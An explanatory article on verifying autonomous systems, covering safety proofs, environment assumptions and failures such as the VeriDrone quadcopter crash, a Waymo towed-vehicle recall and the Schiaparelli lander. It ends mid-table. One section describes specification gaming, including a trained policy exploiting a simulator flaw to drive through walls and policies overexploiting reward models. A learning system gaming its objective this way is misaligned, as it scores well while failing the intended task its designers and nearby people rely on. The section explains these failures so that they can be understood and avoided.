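# Specification gaming and unmodelled environment features as causes of failure in autonomous systems

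## What does it mean to verify an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions in response to what it senses, without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, pilotless aircraft and household robots. Many of them work near people, so before putting them into service, their builders want evidence that they will not do harm. Testing is enough for many engineered products, but Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that autonomous robots need something stronger, because they depend on elaborate decision-making software and increasingly take on safety-critical work.

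Verification means showing, by proof, exhaustive search or testing, that a system meets its specification, a written statement of what the system must do or avoid. The specification may be a logical property ("the distance to every obstacle is always greater than zero"), a test with a pass mark, or a reward, which is a numerical score that a learning system is trained to increase.

An autonomous machine runs in a loop. Sensors take measurements, software uses them to pick an action, and actuators such as motors and brakes carry it out. The environment responds, and the sensors measure the result. The rule that picks actions from observations is called the policy, and it may be a few lines of hand-written code or a large neural network. The outcome depends on the whole loop. For example, the same braking command can stop a robot in time on carpet but too late on wet tile. Engineers therefore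 verify a system model, which is a mathematical or simulated description of the machine and its surroundings. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes the usual arrangement, in which a verification program takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns a yes or no answer on whether the property holds.

### Proof, model checking and simulation

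A proof derives the property from the model's equations and rules in logical steps. Engineers usually build it with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step. The great advantage of a proof is that it can use symbols in place of specific numbers. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) leaves a robot's top speed, braking power and reaction time as symbols, so one theorem covers all their values and infinitely many possible runs. The paper uses a hybrid model, which combines the discrete decisions of software with continuous physical motion.

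In model checking, the engineer describes the system and its environment as a set of states with permitted moves between them, and a program searches every reachable state for a violation of the property. If it finds one, it can output the sequence of moves that led there, known as a counterexample. Rushby (2005), in *Formal Methods for Dependable Robots In Human-Centered Environments*, reported a check of about 259 trillion states in a few hours, for the start-up of a safety-critical computer architecture. But the number of states multiplies with each added component, which limits what a model checker can handle. Theorem proving does not have this problem, as Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018) point out in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, but a model checker has the advantage that it can sometimes work directly on the finished code.

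In simulation testing, engineers run the policy many times in an artificial world, vary the conditions, and record the violations. This is much cheaper than field trials. It also suits machines that see through cameras and neural networks, for which a formal specification of the vision component may be impossible to write. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for such machines, instead checks the behaviour of the whole closed-loop system. Simulation can reveal a fault but cannot show that none exists, because it tests only the scenarios that engineers run. Behaviour in simulation also differs from behaviour in the physical world, a problem known as the reality gap. Field trials avoid this gap but cover only the conditions present on the day.

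### A robot in front of a wall

The simplest theorem of Mitsch and colleagues shows what a proof of safety involves. Take its straight-line case: a robot drives towards a wall at speed v. It can accelerate by at most A, its brakes slow it by at least b, and its controller makes a fresh decision at least every ε seconds. The property is that the distance d to the wall always stays above zero. The controller may always brake. It may accelerate only if

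d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The first term is the distance the robot needs to stop from speed v. The second allows for the delay of up to ε seconds before the controller can act again. In the worst case, the robot accelerates for the full ε seconds and covers εv + Aε²/2. It is then faster by Aε, which lengthens the braking distance by A/b times the distance covered during the delay.

The proof works by induction over control cycles. It shows that d is always greater than v²/(2b), so the robot always has room to stop. This is true at the start, when the robot stands still away from the wall. Braking preserves it, because the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink together. Accelerating preserves it too, because the controller has checked the inequality first. With a speed of 1 metre per second, A and b both at 1 metre per second squared, and a cycle of 0.05 seconds, the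 required distance is 0.61 metres. Doubling b reduces it to 0.33 metres.

For the result to hold of an actual robot, a good deal must be true of the world:

- The brakes deliver at least b on the floor where the robot is driving.
- The motor never accelerates the robot by more than A.
- The controller completes every cycle within ε seconds.
- The wall does not move.
- The sensors detect the wall and give the right distance and speed.
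- The robot is a point, or the measured distance already allows for its size.
- The robot starts from rest and drives only forwards.
- The code on the robot implements the rule in the proof.

These conditions are environment assumptions, which must hold in the real world for the verified result to apply there. Other theorems in the same work relax some of them. One allows for error in the position sensor by adding the maximum error to the safety distance, but it then assumes that the error never exceeds that maximum.

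### From the model to the machine

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of such assumptions, give the general form of a verified claim:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ reads "satisfies", ∧ reads "and", and ⇒ reads "implies".

| Symbol | Meaning | For the robot and the wall |
|---|---|---|
| m | the model | the equations of motion and the stopping rule |
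| x | material from the design stage, such as training data or calibration logs | brake tests on a dry floor, the source of the value b |
| w | the real system | the robot itself |
| e | conditions during operation | the corridor, its floor and the wall, today |
| u | all four together: (w, e, m, x) | this robot in this corridor, paired with this model |
| Ĝ | the abstract guarantee, a property of the model | in every run of the model, d stays above zero |
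| A | the assumption that connects model and world | the eight conditions in the list |
| G | the operational guarantee, a property of the real system | the real robot never hits the wall |

(In this formula A stands for the assumption, not for acceleration.)

Suppose the engineer measured b as 2 metres per second squared on a dry floor, but the corridor has since been mopped and the brakes now achieve only 1. The robot comes within 0.33 metres of the wall at 1 metre per second and accelerates for one last cycle, as the rule permits. It then brakes as hard as it can and hits the wall at about 0.74 metres per second. The proof is still valid, and the model still satisfies Ĝ. But A is false, so we can no longer use the formula to conclude whether G holds. A slower robot would have stopped in time on the same wet floor, but the proof would not have guaranteed it.

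Mitsch and colleagues note that formal verification can show that a model has no faults but not that the model is realistic. If the model assumes a dry floor, for example, more work on the proof cannot reveal that the real floor is wet. To address this gap, they propose a runtime monitor, which is software that checks a condition while the system operates and can raise an alarm or take over.

The idea that a guarantee has two parts is older than robotics verification. Jackson and Zave (1995) worked it out for ordinary software in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*. They separate the requirement R, an effect the customer wants in the world, from the specification S, which for them covers only the machine's behaviour at its interface with the world. The environment properties E are facts that hold whatever the machine does. The developer's task is to find an S that, together with E,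 entails R.

Their example is a turnstile at a zoo, where entries must never exceed payments. The software can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect an entry or make anyone insert a coin. The derivation therefore relies on how the turnstile works. A visitor must push the barrier before entering, and hydraulic damping keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. A programmer can therefore be given a specification that the software can meet, to lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds once the credit has run out. If the damper leaks and visitors can push through faster, the software still meets the specification, but people can enter without paying.

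E corresponds to A in the newer formula, and R to G. Li and colleagues add the model and its data as separate items that can fail to match the world, which matters for machines that learn. One of their examples, which has no counterpart in the turnstile, is the assumption of "no distribution shift", meaning that what the system observes in operation follows the same statistical pattern as the data engineers used to train and calibrate it.

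False assumptions are easy to make in good faith. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speed rises, on the assumptions that a rise means the driver has pressed the accelerator and that the driver presses it to set off. The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but the first is false. Starting the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day the handbrake may release when the driver doesn't intend to move.

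### What a model leaves out

Limits on computation are one reason a model can't include every feature of the environment, such as the air conditioning or the wet floor. Rushby noted in 2005 that tools for hybrid systems could handle about five continuous variables, and a newer method perhaps twenty. Describing the position, heading and speed of a robot on a flat floor takes four variables, before any moving obstacles are added. Mitsch and colleagues went further with theorem proving, but they still modelled the robot as a point to keep the proof manageable. According to Farrell and colleagues, models often ignore the environment or treat it as static and known in advance, and making them more realistic often makes them intractable.

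Labour also limits what can be modelled. *Sciduction* (2012) says that modelling the timing of one relatively simple microcontroller takes several months. Nobody knows how to describe some things, such as the intentions of every driver and pedestrian in city traffic. An unmodelled feature is something in the real environment or machine that affects behaviour but is absent from the system model. It may have been left out deliberately to simplify the model, or because nobody thought of it.

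A proof of safety can still hold when its model leaves things out, provided that the model over-approximates the real system. Rushby distinguishes models that over-approximate, which allow more behaviour than the real system has, from models that under-approximate, which allow less. If no behaviour in the larger set is dangerous, then no real behaviour is dangerous. Mitsch and colleagues let moving obstacles travel in any direction at any speed up to a limit V, which includes movement far more reckless than that of most pedestrians. The robot must therefore be more cautious. If obstacles may move at 2 metres per second, and the robot has a 0.1-second cycle and can speed up or brake at 2 metres per second squared, its safe speed through a door with 25 centimetres of clearance is zero.

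An under-approximating model excludes some of the real system's behaviour, for example by limiting the number of faults or capping a queue at two items. Any violation found in the model can also happen in the real system, so such models are good for finding bugs. In Rushby's experience, a complete search of a reduced model finds more bugs than a partial search of the full one. But even if the search finds no violations, the excluded behaviour may still contain some.

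A model can be too broad in one respect and too narrow in another. The wall model covers every reaction delay up to ε, but with b set at 2 it contains no run in which the robot slows by only 1, which the mopped floor makes possible. An unmodelled feature threatens a safety proof when it lets the real system behave in a way the model rules out.

### Two routes to failure

Nothing in the robot steers it towards wet floors, so it meets them only by chance. The risk therefore depends on how often people mop, and a long record of ordinary driving gives some evidence of how large that risk is.

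Optimisation can make a system rely on a simulator flaw that ordinary operation would almost never expose. Suppose that engineers train a robot's policy in a simulator, with a reward for crossing a building quickly and a penalty for collisions, and that the simulator checks for collisions only every tenth of a second. At 2 metres per second, the robot covers 20 centimetres between checks, so it can pass through a wall 10 centimetres thick without the simulator registering a collision. A cautious hand-written controller might run for years in that simulator without encountering the flaw. Training compares many policies and keeps the ones that score best, which favours policies that go through the wall because that route is the quickest.

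Model exploitation occurs when optimisation favours a policy because the model is wrong about it, so the policy scores well in the model and badly in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when their order in the real environment is the reverse. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. It also notes that outside adversaries can take advantage of a poor model. Model exploitation requires no adversary, because the optimiser is part of the system's own design.

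Specification gaming is a failure of the objective. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A harmless example is a robot that satisfies the wall theorem by never leaving its charging dock. Mitsch and colleagues were aware of this and proved separately that their robot can also reach a goal. The same problem can arise when the objective is a reward model, a trained network that scores behaviour in place of a hand-written objective, because a policy may find behaviour that the network scores too highly.

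Specification gaming and unmodelled environment features overlap in the literature. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, so they also class exploiting a simulator flaw as specification gaming. Separate terms are useful because the repairs differ. Engineers would need to improve the objective for a robot that sits in its dock, but the simulator for one that drives through walls.

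Neither specification gaming nor a failure caused by an unmodelled environment feature is a software bug in the ordinary sense, where a program departs from what its author intended. A simulator may contain such a bug, as the one with the thin walls does, but the learning algorithm that exploits it is working properly. Krakovna and colleagues blame specification gaming on the statement of the task, not on the algorithm. They add that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weak one misses, so switching to a better optimiser can cause a new failure.

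## How did a drone with a machine-checked safety proof crash?

In July 2015, the VeriDrone research team at the University of California, San Diego, reported that its four-rotor drone had crashed while running software the team had proved safe. The proof contained no error. Over the following weeks, the team found three separate faults, all in places where the model differed from the real aircraft, and described each on the project's blog.

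### What the team proved

The software was a runtime monitor that sat between the pilot's controls and the existing flight software. It replaced any command that could take the quadcopter out of a rectangular box with a floor, a ceiling, a left side and a right side, and it also limited vertical and sideways speed. The team used Coq, a theorem prover, to prove that the quadcopter would never break these limits, whatever the pilot or the autopilot did.

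A simpler monitor from the same project, which limits only speed, shows how a proof can cover every possible pilot. Malecha, Ricketts and colleagues, in *Towards Foundational Verification of Cyber-physical Systems* (2016), set out its rule. Let v be the speed, a the acceleration that the pilot or autopilot proposes, and Δ the longest time between two runs of the monitor. The monitor passes the proposal on if

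v + aΔ ≤ v_max

and otherwise commands zero acceleration. To take some illustrative numbers, suppose the limit is 5 metres per second, the current speed is 4.99 and the monitor runs every 0.01 seconds. A proposed acceleration of 2 metres per second squared would bring the speed to 5.01, so the monitor substitutes zero. The proof works by induction, like the one for the robot and the wall. The speed starts below the limit, and neither of the monitor's two choices can take it over the limit before the next run. Because the proof puts no condition on a, it holds equally for a careless pilot and a faulty autopilot.

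The box monitor followed the same principle but had to account for more physics. A quadcopter moves sideways by rolling, or tilting left or right so that part of its thrust points sideways. It pitches to move forwards or backwards, and it yaws to turn on the spot. The monitor dealt only with throttle and roll, because the box had no front or back, and its design assumed the yaw angle was always zero. The design also relied on the attitude controller, the part of the flight software that drives the motors to reach a requested tilt, and assumed it responded instantly. According to VeriDrone, control engineers commonly make that simplification when tilt changes much faster than speed and position.

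The phrase "whatever the autopilot did" applies only to the commands arriving at the monitor. Those could be anything, but the proof was valid only if the attitude controller, which came after the monitor, carried out the monitor's commands correctly.

### The fall at full throttle

In the first flight test, the pilot, Sorin Lerner, held a constant altitude and tried to fly out through the left side of the box, and the monitor stopped him. He then pushed the throttle to maximum while still steering left, to see whether the monitor could enforce the left side and the ceiling together. The quadcopter should have climbed along the boundary, but it dropped straight down and crashed before he could switch the monitor off. Smaller throttle commands at the same boundary had moved it up and down without trouble.

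The explanation starts with the monitor's decision rule. The monitor first split the pilot's command, a thrust A at a roll angle θ, into a sideways part A sin θ and a vertical part A cos θ. It checked each part for safety and then acted on the first row of this table that applied:

| Condition | Command that the monitor issued |
|---|---|
| Both parts are safe | The pilot's command, unchanged |
| The vertical part is safe and within the vertical braking range | The pilot's vertical acceleration, with a default sideways one |
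| The sideways part is safe and within the sideways braking range | The pilot's sideways acceleration, with a default vertical one |
| Anything else | Default accelerations in both directions |

Lerner was steering into the left boundary, so the sideways part of his command was unsafe. The vertical part was safe, but full throttle lay outside the vertical braking range, so the monitor went on to the last row and issued both defaults instead of the expected response, which was to let him climb while holding him off the boundary.

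The braking range was the range of accelerations that the monitor could use to stop the quadcopter short of a boundary. The team applied this condition even to commands that needed no braking, because the attitude controller responds fast enough only at modest roll angles, and every combination of accelerations within the two ranges was achievable at such angles. The condition was probably stricter than necessary. A stronger vertical thrust needs less tilt to produce the same sideways acceleration, so the quadcopter may well have been capable of the climb that the monitor rejected.

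In the model, the refusal to climb was harmless. The quadcopter was hovering and its default vertical acceleration in that situation was zero, so it would keep hovering. The pilot could not climb, but the theorem guaranteed only that the quadcopter would stay within its limits.

The real quadcopter, however, took throttle settings, not accelerations. The relationship between the two varies from one machine to another, so the team had to measure it by experiment, but on the day of the flight they forgot to. The monitor therefore used a default relationship that had worked well in a simulator but greatly underestimated the throttle the real machine needed. When the monitor commanded a hover, the motors produced much less lift than the quadcopter's weight.

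VeriDrone does not report the size of the shortfall. If the thrust were, for example, 70% of what a hover requires, the quadcopter would accelerate downwards at 30% of gravity, or 2.9 metres per second squared. It would fall about 1.5 metres in the first second, and from a height of 5 metres it would hit the ground in less than two seconds.

The same calibration error would have weakened the monitor's attempt to stop the fall, even though the monitor ran a hundred times a second and had a floor to enforce. If it had commanded an upward acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the quadcopter would have needed a thrust of 11.8 newtons per kilogram. It would have produced only 70% of that, or 8.3, which is too little to counter gravity, so it would have kept accelerating downwards at about 1.5 metres per second squared. Under these assumptions, the monitor would have had to command more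 than 4.2 metres per second squared upwards just to stop the fall from getting faster. It could not detect the mismatch between its commands and their effects. That requires a different kind of monitor, which checks the model itself.

The smaller throttle commands probably worked because the monitor converted the pilot's throttle into an acceleration and then converted the vertical part back, so an error in the conversion would largely have cancelled out. The default command began as an acceleration, so the error reached the motors in full.

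The false assumption was that the throttle computed for a given acceleration would produce that acceleration on this quadcopter. The simulator could not have exposed the error because the default calibration suited the simulator. The error showed up only in a real flight, when two extreme commands coincided.

### Left, right, east and west

The team got the quadcopter flying again, but more tests revealed a new and worse problem. VeriDrone's *Improper quadcopter orientation* (2015) recounts that while Lerner had the quadcopter hovering well inside the box, it would suddenly roll hard to the right, as though it had crossed the left boundary. The flight logs showed sideways positions that looked wrong by as much as 50 metres.

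The team first suspected that their code had interfered with the sensor fusion software, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of position and speed. They logged the raw GPS readings and found the same apparent errors there, even with the monitor off. They also considered crash damage to the GPS unit, but the quadcopter had flown after the crash without GPS trouble. They then wondered whether the autopilot shut down the GPS to save power in the flight mode they were using, which does not need a position. They spent a long time searching through about 600,000 lines of autopilot code and emailed its developers, who said the autopilot did not do this.

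The team did not check what the sideways position, X, meant until after several more frustrating flights. In the autopilot, X ran east-west, whichever way the quadcopter faced. The direction of a roll depended on how the quadcopter had been facing when they switched it on. The roll direction had happened to line up with X in the first test but not in the later ones, so the strange readings recorded real movement in a direction the team had believed irrelevant.

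A little trigonometry shows how much this matters. Let ψ be the heading error, measured clockwise from the heading at which a roll to the right moves the quadcopter due east. Write a_s for the sideways acceleration that comes from rolling and a_f for the forward acceleration that comes from pitching. The acceleration along the east-west axis is

a_X = a_s cos ψ + a_f sin ψ

The monitor was designed as if a_X and a_s were equal, which is correct when the heading ψ is zero. The table shows the effect of other headings. Its last column is an example in which a quadcopter approaches a boundary at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared by rolling, with no pitch.

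| Heading error | Share of roll acceleration that acts on X | Share of forward acceleration that acts on X | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0% | 1.0 m |
| 10° | 98% | 17% | 1.02 m |
| 60° | 50% | 87% | 2.0 m |
| 90° | 0% | 100% | Never stops |
| 180° | −100% | 0% | Speeds up |

With a 90° error, the monitor has no control over X, the coordinate it is supposed to protect. At 180°, its control is reversed, so a roll meant to bring the quadcopter back from the western boundary drives it further west. Even errors of a few degrees, which barely weaken the braking, let some of the pilot's forward and backward commands affect X, and the monitor placed no limit on those commands.

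Here the false assumption was that yaw was zero, meaning that the quadcopter's left and right matched west and east in its position data. The assumption happened to be true during the first flight, so that flight didn't reveal the error. Later flights revealed it only because someone had put the quadcopter down facing a different way.

The team's immediate fix was to set the initial orientation correctly before each flight. They also planned to have the monitor take yaw into account. The formula suggests that this requires more than a change of coordinates. At a yaw of 90°, only pitch can move the quadcopter east or west, so a monitor that adjusts only roll and throttle still could not control that motion. Other machines have also failed because their models left out orientation.

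### Stuck outside the box

The first flight also had a problem near the edge of the box, where the monitor sometimes overrode Lerner when he tried to steer back towards the middle, the safest thing he could have done. VeriDrone's *Quadcopter stuck outside boundaries* (2015) explains that the quadcopter was slightly outside the box, usually by less than a metre. There, the safety check rejected every acceleration the pilot proposed, including those that would have brought the quadcopter back, so the monitor fell back on its default.

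The default worked separately in each direction. The monitor commanded an acceleration towards the middle of the box if the quadcopter was moving away from it, and zero acceleration if the quadcopter was already moving towards it. If the quadcopter is at rest outside the box, the monitor accelerates it inwards, but when the monitor runs again 0.01 seconds later, the quadcopter is already moving inwards, so the acceleration stops. With an illustrative acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the quadcopter is then moving at 0.02 metres per second. At that speed it needs 50 seconds to cover one metre in still air, and even a light breeze can cancel the movement.

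This default may also explain the violent rolls in the orientation tests. When the quadcopter is at right angles to the expected heading, rolling doesn't change X, so the quadcopter never starts moving towards the middle. The monitor therefore repeats its command every 0.01 seconds, and a correction meant to last an instant becomes a sustained hard roll.

The model included no wind or other force that could push the quadcopter out of the box, and the team falsely assumed that no such force would act on the real one. They had proved that, in the model, a quadcopter that started inside the box would stay there, so they saw no reason to prove anything about the space outside. Lerner exposed the assumption when he tried to steer the quadcopter back in.

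Measuring the throttle would have prevented the crash, and turning the quadcopter round would have fixed the orientation fault. Wind is harder, since no model can include every gust, and VeriDrone treats small excursions from the box as inevitable. But the team could change the specification, which contained no requirement for a quadcopter that had already left the box.

### Proving that the quadcopter comes back

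VeriDrone's *Model meets reality* (2015) proposes such a requirement. A quadcopter that starts near the box should stay near it, and one that starts outside should return. Control theory has a family of definitions for behaviour like this around an equilibrium, a point where a system remains once it gets there. A quadcopter under a pilot's control has no such point, but it does have a region that it should never leave, so the team replaced distance to the equilibrium with distance to the safe region. Writing d for that distance, the adapted definitions are:

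- Lyapunov stability: d remains as small as one likes, provided that it starts small enough.
- Asymptotic stability: in addition, d shrinks towards zero as time goes on.
- Exponential stability: in addition, d shrinks at least as fast as an exponential curve, so that d(t) ≤ C·d(0)·e^(−λt) for some positive constants C and λ.

The safe region here has to be slightly smaller than the box, because it can include only those combinations of position and speed from which the quadcopter can still stay inside. For example, a quadcopter one metre below the ceiling and climbing at 3 metres per second is inside the box, but if it can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 2.25 metres to stop. With the region defined this way, the original theorem becomes a special case, because a quadcopter that starts in the region has d(0) = 0, and the exponential bound then keeps d at zero.

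The team favoured exponential stability because Lyapunov stability would let a quadcopter hover just outside the boundary forever, and asymptotic stability sets no limit on how long the return may take. In the windless model, the monitor that got stuck does bring a stationary quadcopter back, at 0.02 metres per second.

But even exponential stability may be too weak a requirement unless the specification also fixes the rate. For a quadcopter that starts at rest within a metre of the box, the same 50-second crawl satisfies the exponential bound with C = 1 and λ = 0.02 per second. The team could therefore prove that some λ exists and still get, for small excursions, much the same behaviour it wanted to rule out. If the specification required λ = 0.5 per second with the same C, a one-metre excursion would have to shrink to a centimetre in about nine seconds.

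A steady wind keeps the quadcopter outside the box even when the monitor is designed to return it quickly, as the team recognised. Suppose the monitor commands an inward acceleration of k·d, where d is the distance outside the box, plus some damping to prevent oscillation. In still air this brings the quadcopter back exponentially fast. If a wind pushes it outwards with a constant acceleration w, it comes to rest where the two accelerations balance, at d = w/k. If k is 1 per second squared and w is 0.5 metres per second squared (both illustrative), it hovers half a metre outside the box indefinitely. A larger k reduces the distance but never to zero. The stability proof remains correct for the model without wind, just as the original safety proof did.

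As a remedy, the team considered adding an integral term, the "I" in the PID controller, a standard industrial design. This term adds up the error over time, so while the quadcopter is outside the box, the inward command keeps growing until it outweighs the wind. A proof about such a monitor would still have to assume a limit on the wind, because a strong enough wind overpowers any motor. The team also considered treating the problem as optimisation, with the monitor minimising some measure of badness, such as the distance from the safe region.

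The VeriDrone team had not yet tried any of these proposals in flight when it published them in October 2015. By 2016, Malecha and colleagues had begun to verify stability and robustness in Coq. They describe robustness as a way to "blame violations of properties on disturbances". A robustness theorem can show that if the quadcopter leaves the box, an outside force such as wind must be responsible. They had to model unpredictable forces, which their earlier work had left out, and they said they had only made a start.

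### What the proof did achieve

None of the three faults contradicted the theorem, and the theorem was useful. It covered every sequence of commands that could reach the monitor, which no programme of flight tests could do, and it did not require anyone to verify the pilot's behaviour or the software that issued the commands. The box monitor was correctly enforcing the left boundary in the minutes before the crash.

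Machine checking also caught mistakes that would otherwise have gone into the proofs. Malecha and colleagues adapted a known technique for reasoning about continuous motion. Several of their early versions were unsound for subtle reasons, which they discovered only when they tried to complete the technique's proof in Coq. The project was also extending its proofs to the C code, to rule out problems such as rounding errors that don't appear in a model with exact real numbers. This is useful, but it would not have prevented the crash, because perfectly compiled code would have sent the same inadequate throttle to the motors.

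The same methods worked better for a monitor that only had to keep the quadcopter below a maximum altitude. Unlike the box monitor, it sat directly before the motors and adjusted the four motor values itself. In its first flight, which the VeriDrone team filmed, the pilot held the throttle fully up throughout. The quadcopter climbed to about the 10-metre limit and stopped. When the pilot switched the monitor off, the quadcopter shot upwards, which confirmed that the monitor had been holding it down. With the monitor on, the quadcopter had slightly exceeded the limit, which the team put down to sensor and actuator noise that their proofs did not yet allow for.

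In September 2015, after the trouble with the box monitor, the team tested the altitude limiter again with aggressive flying. The pilot flew up to the limit while moving fast to the right, then held full throttle while yawing and making other movements. VeriDrone reported that the limiter kept engaging and held the quadcopter within bounds, while leaving the pilot in control of the other directions.

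A ceiling is relatively easy to enforce, even with some errors. The mistake about heading could not have affected this test, because height does not depend on which way the quadcopter faces. Tilting the quadcopter diverts some of its thrust away from the climb, and a shortage of thrust also makes it less likely to break through a ceiling. The same shortage is dangerous when a monitor has to keep the quadcopter above a floor. Excess thrust has the opposite effect, making the ceiling harder to enforce and the floor easier.

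## What happens when a model leaves out orientation?

The VeriDrone heading fault arose because the monitor's design assumed that the quadcopter always faced the same way. Designers have good reasons for simplifications like this. Modelling a rigid body's position and velocity takes six variables, and modelling its attitude (roll, pitch and yaw) and the rates at which those angles change takes another six. Rotation also brings sines and cosines into the equations, but the automatic procedures that complete many proofs work on polynomials.

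Work on a surgical robot suggests that including orientation makes a safety proof harder. In *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software*, Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides (2013) began with a tool that moved along one axis towards a fixed stop, and the theorem prover completed the safety proof almost automatically. They then allowed the boundary to lie at any angle in a plane, and added a realistic delay and a varying force. The new proof had 1,582 steps and took 19 minutes to check, though the angle accounts for only part of that growth.

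A model may leave out the machine's own orientation, as with the drone, or the orientation of an object whose motion the machine has to predict. A reward can also leave out orientation, as when a robot arm learned to flip a Lego block instead of stacking it.

### A pickup truck towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road. Part of the pickup stuck out into the travel lane on the right. A driverless car belonging to Waymo, a robotaxi company, came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, neither Waymo car was carrying passengers, and nobody was hurt.

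Waymo reported the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software could wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle to the tow truck because its rearmost axle was steered sharply. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles.

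The geometry of towing explains why the mismatch persisted. When a tow truck pulls a pickup backwards, the rearmost axle is the pickup's front axle, whose wheels steer. Let v be the towing speed, L the distance from the towing point to those wheels, β the angle between the pickup and the road, and δ the angle of the wheels relative to the pickup's body. If the tow truck drives straight and the wheels don't slip sideways, then

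dβ/dt = −(v/L) · sin(β + δ)/cos δ

When the pickup's wheels are straight, δ is zero and the pickup swings into line like an ordinary trailer. At 10 metres per second, with L at 4 metres, an angle of 20° shrinks to less than 2° within 10 metres. When the wheels are turned, the angle keeps changing until β = −δ. A pickup with its wheels locked at 20° therefore travels at 20° to the road for as long as the tow truck drives straight.

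How Waymo's predictor worked is not public. The recall report has a field for the cause of the defect, which Waymo filled in as "NR", for "not reported". Any detailed account is therefore a reconstruction. One possibility is a predictor that infers a vehicle's direction of travel from the direction of its body, which works for almost everything on the road because wheels roll forwards and not sideways. It would fail like this:

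1. The car detects a long body at, say, 20° to the road. The leading end is in the turn lane and the trailing end is in the car's own lane, so the body points forwards and to the left.
2. The predictor extends the motion along the body. At 10 metres per second, that puts the pickup 3.4 metres further left after one second, which is almost the width of a lane.
3. The software that plans the car's path treats the lane as about to clear and does not slow down enough.
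4. The pickup continues straight ahead with one end still in the lane.
5. The next measurement corrects the pickup's position but not the rule, so the new prediction again has the pickup about to leave the lane.

The predictor may instead have classified the pickup as a towed vehicle and predicted that it would swing into line, as the equation predicts for straight wheels, clearing the lane within about a second. The recall report's emphasis on a vehicle "persistently not tracking behind the towing vehicle" fits this explanation at least as well. Neither predictor allows for a vehicle that keeps moving in a direction it isn't pointing. A simpler method that assumed the pickup would continue at its measured velocity would have been right here, although it would do worse with turning cars.

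The second collision probably has the same explanation as the first. Both cars ran the affected software, the pickup was still at the same angle, and neither document mentions any warning passed between the cars. Copies of one program tend to make the same mistake, whereas two human drivers may react differently. Every car in the fleet that meets such a vehicle combination is therefore at risk, although Waymo described these combinations as exceptionally rare and its fleet had driven more than 10 million miles without a driver by February 2024. The recall covered 444 vehicles, which Waymo updated between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024.

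Waymo has not published the pickup's angle, the speeds, whether the cars braked, or what the update changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the new software accounts for any vehicle that travels at an angle to its body or only for badly towed ones.

Other recalls show that motion prediction can fail in several ways. In March 2023, a car from Cruise, another robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out, but the rear section then hid the front one. The software assumed that the hidden front was still moving and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late. The predictor accounted for the connection between the sections, but relied on it even while the visible section was slowing down.

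In April 2025, a robotaxi from Amazon's subsidiary Zoox collided in Las Vegas with a car that had approached slowly at right angles. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the robotaxi predicted the car would continue, so it slowed and steered right, but the car stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction". The mistake concerned what the other driver would do, not the car's orientation, which was ordinary.

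Waymo's more recent recalls concern other problems. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that set off again too early beside stopped school buses, and Sinkewicz's *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (2026) covers closed freeway lanes. The lack of a second recall over towed vehicles is only weak evidence that the update worked, because so few cars meet a towed vehicle in that position.

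### A negative altitude on Mars

Schiaparelli, a test lander built for the European Space Agency (ESA), crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 after its software miscalculated the lander's orientation. Tolker-Nielsen (2017) set out the inquiry's findings in *EXOMARS 2016*.

During the descent, gyroscopes measured how fast the lander was rotating, and the software added up those rates to work out which way it was pointing. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander began to swing beneath it about 2.5 times a second. The rotation exceeded the highest rate the sensor could measure, so the sensor raised a saturation flag. The flag stayed up for about one second, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress*. During that time, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the maximum rate. The lander was actually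 swinging back and forth, so its rotations largely cancelled out. As a result, the software's estimate was wrong by about 165° and showed the lander almost upside down.

An error of 165° in one second implies a sensor limit of very roughly 165° per second. A lander swinging 2.5 times a second reaches that rate when it tilts only about 10° to either side. The engineers had believed the flag lasted 15 milliseconds, which would have produced an error of about 2.5° at the same rate. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only that long.

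The swinging soon died down and the lander descended normally, but with the wrong attitude in memory. This error had no visible effect until the radar came on. The radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software multiplied it by the cosine of the stored tilt to get the altitude. The stored tilt was 165°, which has a cosine of −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 kilometres became an altitude of about −3.6 kilometres.

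| Time (UTC) | Event | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The lander deploys its parachute | Deceleration has reached the set level |
| 14:46:19 | The radar starts | The front shield separated 15 seconds earlier |
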